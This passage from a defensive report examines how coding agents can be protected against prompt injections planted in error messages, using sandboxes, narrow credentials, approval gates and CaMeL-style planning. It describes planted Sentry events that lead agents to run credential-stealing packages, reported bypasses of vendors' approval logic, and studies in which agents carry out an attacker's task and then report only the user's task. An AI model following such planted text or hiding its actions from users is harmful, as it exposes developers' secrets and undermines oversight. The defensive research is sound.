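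### What a signature proves

The second proposal in VATS is to check that an error "actually came from the system" before the model trusts it. The usual method is a digital signature, which the sender computes from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record.

A signature shows which service sent a record, but the record can still contain an attacker's text. If Sentry signed every event that its MCP server returned, an attacker could no longer impersonate Sentry or alter an event on its way to the agent. If each signed record also included a fingerprint of the one before it, the owner could detect a deletion. But Tenet's false event would still pass the check, because Sentry really did receive, store and return it. A signature from CyberArk's weather tool would also be valid, because the tool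 was legitimate and passed on a false error from an outside service.

The writer would have to sign the text to prove who wrote it. A customer's browser can't keep a signing key secret, but the shop's server can, so an agent could reasonably trust a server's signed errors more than errors from browsers. However, the server's signature on the failed order would also cover the customer's "1,000", so the server would have to label those five characters as the customer's before signing the record. The signature would then prove that the label came from the server, and the agent's program could use the label to identify which words to replace or distrust.

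## Limiting what an agent can do after reading an error

If a false event reaches the imaginary shop's agent with its wording intact and the model treats it as real, the damage depends on what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee this, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

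A coding agent with a command line is one of the most general kinds of agent, but it rarely needs all its powers at once. The shop's agent doesn't need to install packages to find out why orders fail, or have the keys to the company's cloud account to fix the form.

### Read-only diagnosis

The owner can let the agent investigate errors but have a person make any changes. The shop's agent would have tools to search logs, open source files and fetch Sentry events, but none to edit files, run packages or change DNS settings. It then couldn't run Tenet's package or redirect the shop's email, however persuasive the log entry. This limit is more reliable than a prompt instruction forbidding fixes, which stopped most models in LogJack but not Llama.

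A tool that sounds read-only may be able to do more than read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, which searches for files but can also execute code on the files it finds. They recommend giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead. Even reading can do harm if the agent can send out what it reads, for example through a web request or a link in a report.

The agent may also repeat planted advice in its diagnosis, such as telling the developer to run a certain package to fix the error. The developer may trust this more than an odd alert in Sentry because it comes from their own agent. The attacker then has to deceive a person as well as a model, which is harder but not impossible.

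### Sandboxes and network limits

Many repairs require running the program's tests, which a read-only agent can't do. An agent that runs them can be confined to a sandbox, where the operating system blocks certain actions by any program the agent starts, regardless of how the command looks or how the model assesses it. According to Vaughan, Codex by default lets the agent change files only inside the current project folder and blocks network access while commands run. Those settings would stop both the download and the leak in Tenet's Sentry attack.

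The agent can still do damage inside the project folder. It could follow the instruction in the jqwik line and delete tests, or write a harmful change into `orders.py` that takes effect when the shop deploys the new version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a less obvious risk, in which a deceived agent adds a malicious package to the code's imports and the developer installs it when the build fails. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox.

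Blocking the whole network is often impractical because projects need to download libraries. Vaughan's sample configuration blocks every address except the npm registry and GitHub's API. But Tenet's command fetched its package from the npm registry, so this configuration would allow the download. GitHub also accepts uploads, so a thief could send stolen data there. The shop would do better to keep its own copies of approved packages and let the agent download only from there. The limits should also cover domain name lookups, since 0DIN's script fetched its harmful command through one.

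Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar design in which a coding agent can use only trusted sources of code and documentation during sensitive actions. They judge that this would make the agent significantly less useful. An agent often needs to look up an unfamiliar error, and the most helpful page may be a stranger's forum post.

### Credentials with narrow rights

A program that the agent starts can usually read the passwords and keys in the developer's environment, which is why Tenet's package could reach cloud accounts. The owner can instead give the agent its own credentials, such as a token that might only allow it to read one Sentry project's errors for an hour. Anyone who stole this token could read only those errors, and only until it expired.

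Giving a credential a short lifetime helps only if the attacker tries to use it later. Changing a DNS setting takes a single request, so a token that allows the change is dangerous even if it expires in five minutes. Preventing that attack requires a token that can't change DNS settings at all. Limiting the token's permissions doesn't help much if the job requires the dangerous one, as when the owner asks an agent to repair the DNS settings.

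Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing an agent's permissions outside the prompt, where the agent cannot change them. The program would check each action against these permissions and count how often the agent had used each approval, so that a one-time approval could not be used twice. They cite a study of developers' instruction files for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the program. Without such a control, a rule such as "never touch the production database" works only as long as the model follows it.

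### Checking commands against a policy

A program can also check each command against a list of rules before running it. The shop might allow the test runner, refuse all package installations, and send anything else to the developer. This would stop Tenet's npx command even if nobody recognised the attack.

The check covers only the command, though, and a safe-looking command can fetch something unsafe, as in 0DIN's demonstration. A rule could catch this only by refusing every script the shop hadn't reviewed. Otherwise, the sandbox would have to block the download.

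Even the command can be hard to interpret. Shells, the programs that run typed commands, have complicated rules for expanding and combining them, and *ParseGap* (2026) describes how a checker may authorise one action while the shell executes another. The paper's stricter checker, ShellPlan, matched the shell's behaviour in all 343 comparisons from recorded coding runs. It also blocked all five live attacks in an unmodified copy of Codex, though five attacks is a small test. However, it scored 0 out of 108 on sequences from another agent, OpenHands, in which commands depended on earlier changes of folder, as they routinely do in developers' work.

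Where the check runs also matters. Vaughan proposes a script that runs before each call to Sentry's MCP server and rejects text containing risky commands. By his own description, a script at that point receives the tool's input, which is the agent's query. The planted text arrives later, in the result. To stop the attack, the script would have to inspect that result or the command the agent later sends to the shell.

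Some checks use a model to judge whether an action serves the user's request. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested one such check, Task Shield, on AgentDojo. The paper's own attack succeeded 32% to 55% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 4% to 20% with Task Shield. Repairs planted in error messages may be harder for Task Shield to stop than AgentDojo's attacks, because they seem to serve the user's request.

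### Human approval

A person who reads each command can notice things that a rule would miss, such as the unfamiliar package name at Nutrient. Requiring approval also stops attacks that nobody foresaw, if the person understands the command and thinks about it before approving.

The usual objection to requiring human approval is that people start approving commands without thinking. A debugging session can involve dozens of harmless commands, and a planted diagnostic command looks much like the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that frequent approval requests defeat the purpose of automation. Many people who use agents also can't tell what an obscure command does.

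An agent can ask for approval less often if it works in a sandbox without secrets. It can run tests and edit files there freely, and the developer needs to approve only what crosses the sandbox's boundary, such as a new package or a finished change to the code. A developer who reviews three requests a day is more likely to look up a package name than one who reviews two hundred. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when a program held their external actions in a queue to be checked first.

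An approval request must also show what the action will do. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that approval prompts in six products could hide an action's real effect, and that the vendors disagreed about whether this was their responsibility or the user's.

### One planted error in three settings

This example compares the same attack under different limits. The shop's developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors in Sentry, one of which is a false event that recommends a diagnostic package. The example assumes that the model treats the event as genuine every time. With automatic approval or approval of each command, the agent works on the developer's machine with the developer's credentials. In the sandbox, the agent has a read-only copy of the code, no credentials and no network access, and a separate program fetches the errors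 for it.

| Step | Automatic approval | Approval for each command | Read-only in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the open errors | It receives the false event | The developer approves a routine query, and the agent receives the event | It receives the false event |
| The model generates the planted command | The automatic check lets it through as a normal diagnostic | The developer sees the command and decides | The sandbox refuses network access, so the download fails |
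| The package runs | It runs with all the developer's rights | It runs only if the developer approved it | It never runs |
| The package looks for secrets | It finds cloud keys and sends them out | The same happens if it runs | There are no secrets to find |
| The agent reports to the developer | It may say that it has fixed the error | After a refusal, it may try another fix or ask for help | It may recommend that the developer run the package |

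If the developer must approve each command, stopping the attack depends on one decision about one line of text. In the sandbox, the attack fails at the second step even if no one is paying attention, but it could still succeed if the developer follows the agent's recommendation on an ordinary machine. The sandboxed agent also can't finish the repair, so the developer would have to make the change if the error were genuine.

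The first column assumes that the automatic check makes a mistake. Such checks stop some attacks, and approval rules may have contributed to the refusals by Gemini CLI and Codex in the VATS experiment. But AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a test in which planted text led to code execution in the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex.

### Flaws in the approval logic

The software that enforces rules and approvals can have bugs. In July 2026 the security company Novee reported flaws in the automated workflows of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, got past the safeguards in all three. Meged tested the workflows in the vendors' own code repositories, using the vendors' default configurations.

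The flaws all arose because one part of the program decided that something was safe, and a later part relied on that decision when it no longer held. For example, a command may be harmless when its output stays private, but not if the next step publishes the output. A website on an approved list may also contain text that an attacker wrote. Meged said that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual vulnerabilities were in these decisions about trust.

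Anthropic's workflow disclosed secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported and paid him, but he found further bypasses over several rounds. Google's program failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured, and Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of locations, but one stage of a workflow could leave files that the next stage trusted.

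eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three vendors released mitigations and that Google changed how its agent decides what to trust when nobody is present to approve actions. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The vendors' fixes may not protect those projects until their owners change the settings.

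These findings are a reason to rely less on an agent's built-in approval logic and more on limits outside it. A workflow cannot disclose a key that its owner never gave it, whatever mistakes its program makes. Meged advises companies to trace where an agent's output goes next and look for any later step that has more privileges than the agent. In the shop, such a step might be an automated job that reads the agent's report and deploys the recommended change.

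### Defaults and recommendations

By default, Codex restricts commands with a sandbox, while Claude Code now relies on auto mode, in which software rather than a person approves most actions. Automatic approval is meant to reduce the number of wrong decisions, and a sandbox limits the harm from those that still occur. The two can be used together, and anyone who leaves auto mode on has more reason to add a sandbox.

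Sentry, a monitoring company, intends its MCP server for agents with a human in the loop, but the company can't enforce this because the developer's agent decides whether to ask anyone before running a command.

A setting can also protect less than its description suggests. Vaughan recommends making Codex ask for approval of MCP calls, and writes that every action based on MCP data would then need a keypress. But the agent uses MCP only to fetch the false event, then runs the planted command through the command line, which has its own approval setting. A developer who turned on approval only for MCP could approve the harmless query without ever seeing the planted command.

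After the Novee findings, eSecurity Planet recommended minimal privileges, isolated execution and continuous monitoring, and SC Media relayed Novee's advice to limit the permissions of access tokens. None of these measures depends on recognising planted text.

### Whether the agent's reply reveals the attack

A developer who approves nothing in advance might still notice an attack when the agent reports what it did. In a study published in August 2026, Lee and colleagues tested how often this is possible. They ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo on four models, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each final reply revealed the attacker's action. They call a successful attack "covert" if the reply does not mention the attacker's action.

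The table shows the results without defences, as shares of all attempts. The existing attack is the strongest one that AgentDojo already contained, an urgent note that claims to come from the user. Lee and colleagues designed the new one to stay out of the reply:

| Model | Existing attack succeeded | Succeeded covertly | New attack succeeded | Succeeded covertly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
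| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

On every model, at least half of the existing attack's successes were covert, although nobody had designed it to be covert. Other attacks were much more visible. One that imitated conversation turns succeeded 32.1% of the time on Llama, but covertly only 2.6% of the time.

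To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks. An agent's final reply tends to describe the last thing it did. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's, so it reported on the user's task. In 71% of the visible cases, it stopped after the attacker's task. The new attack uses this pattern by steering the agent back to the user's task.

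Planted errors probably have this effect without any special design. A false repair step comes before the real work, as in CyberArk's calculator attack, which ended with the right answer. The shop's agent would run the diagnostic, fix the form, and report that orders now go through.

Defences reduced the number of successful attacks but did not make the remaining ones easier to notice. With Task Shield on, the new attack succeeded 11.2% of the time on Qwen3, and nearly all of those successes (10.8% of attempts) were covert. The check may stop actions that look unrelated to the user's task, which would leave mostly attacks that look related to it.

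The study may overstate how much users miss, because it looked only at the final reply. Coding agents often display their commands as they run, so a developer who watches could see more. The study may also understate the problem, because the judge counted any mention of an attack as making it visible, but a developer who reads "I ran the recommended diagnostic" would have no particular reason to suspect anything. The models are also older and smaller than those in current coding products. Even so, a reply that mentions no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and the developer should check a command log that the agent cannot edit.

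### Planning before reading

The limits so far restrict an agent's actions but let planted text influence which of the permitted actions it takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that also restrict this influence:

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does, if the text is only in the results |
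| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second, without tools, reads outside text | The values that the second model returns |
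| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read outside text | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a query | The query, and anything that comes back from it |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes outside text when the program calls it. A special interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to someone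 who isn't allowed to read it.

For the shop's failing tests, the planning model might write this, with `reader` standing for the quarantined model:

```
trace  = run_tests()
place  = reader("Which file caused the error?", trace)
source = read_file(place)
patch  = reader("Write a fix", trace, source)
write_file(place, patch)
run_tests()
```

If the trace contains a planted instruction to install a package, the instruction might mislead `reader`, but the program has no step that installs anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that in dual LLM designs with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

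A wrong answer can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the deceived reader copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends it. The policy can stop this if the system records where data came from, but tracking only the data doesn't prevent every leak. If a program takes one of two paths depending on the reader's answer, a deceived reader can base that answer on a secret. Anyone who can see which path the program took then learns something about the secret, even though the program never sent it.

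### Why debugging is hard to plan in advance

The shop's program above works only if the error comes from a file in the project. If the tests fail because the tabulate library is missing, the right next step is to install it, which the program cannot do. The planning model wrote the program before the tests ran, so its input did not include the error. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends holding the plan fixed once the agent starts to read untrusted data. But a debugging agent needs the error in order to plan, and the error is usually the first untrusted data it reads.

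Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for an assistant that runs operating system commands, since the choice of command may depend on the results of earlier ones. They also note that a database agent that never reads its query results can't judge whether they answer the question. For software engineering, the safest design they propose is a dual LLM in which the quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strict format, such as one that limits method names to 30 characters. The coding agent then sees no explanations or examples, which are often the most useful part of an error message.

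The planner could write branches in advance for several kinds of error. One might edit a file, another might install a missing package from an approved list, and a third might ask the developer. Planted text could then make the agent take the wrong branch, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering", but could not create a new one. This would suit a team that keeps seeing the same faults, but it would do little for unfamiliar ones, which developers most want help with.

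Another difficulty is that the program has to process a tool's output before any planning model has seen an example of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well, which they see as a modest, one-time job. Describing the output is manageable for a tool that returns a calendar, but compilers, test runners and libraries all print errors in their own formats, and a new version can change the format.

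The last two lines of the shop's program have a more serious problem. The quarantined model writes `patch` after reading the trace, so planted text can influence the patch, which `run_tests()` then executes. An attacker could therefore get the agent to run harmful code without adding a tool call. A policy could forbid writing untrusted data into source files, but then the agent couldn't fix anything. For debugging, CaMeL still needs a sandbox for the tests and a person to review the patch.

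### The cost in completed tasks

Measurements of how much these designs reduce task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger reduction on AssetOpsBench, where one agent divides professional tasks among four specialists. They ran 112 tasks, without attacks, on five models. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

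Stronger models lose less, which suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at writing plans. Better planning can't solve the whole problem, because the planner still doesn't know what an error message will contain.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass text to one another. The first agent treats a database entry as untrusted data but copies it into a request to a second agent, which reads the whole request as instructions from its user. Sentry's Seer passed planted advice to Cursor in much the same way. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately. Its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately.

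In their security tests, on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the benefit depended heavily on the model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But most of the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so in this test the defenses added no security to offset the loss of completed tasks. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not resist attacks that adapt.

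Some published figures measure how many tasks an agent completes during an attack, which can be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in AgentDojo the planted text sometimes replaces information that the task requires, such as the details of a bill the user wants to pay. The agent could not complete that task under any defence, so results from runs without attacks better show how much a defence reduces the agent's ability to complete tasks.

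More flexible designs seem to reduce task completion less. Wen and colleagues criticise fixed plans for preventing agents from adapting. Their own system, AGENTSYS, lets the main agent choose each step after reading a few extracted fields, and it did not reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo. Shah and Kathrotia cite another system, RTBAS, which tracks where data came from and stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss of completed tasks. AGENTSYS's flexibility makes its guarantee weaker than CaMeL's, since a false value in an extracted field can change the agent's next action.

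None of these benchmarks is made up of debugging tasks. In AgentDojo's office tasks, an agent can usually work out the steps from the request alone. Fixed plans would probably hurt performance more in debugging. To measure how much, a developer would have to run CaMeL on real failing programs, with and without planted errors.
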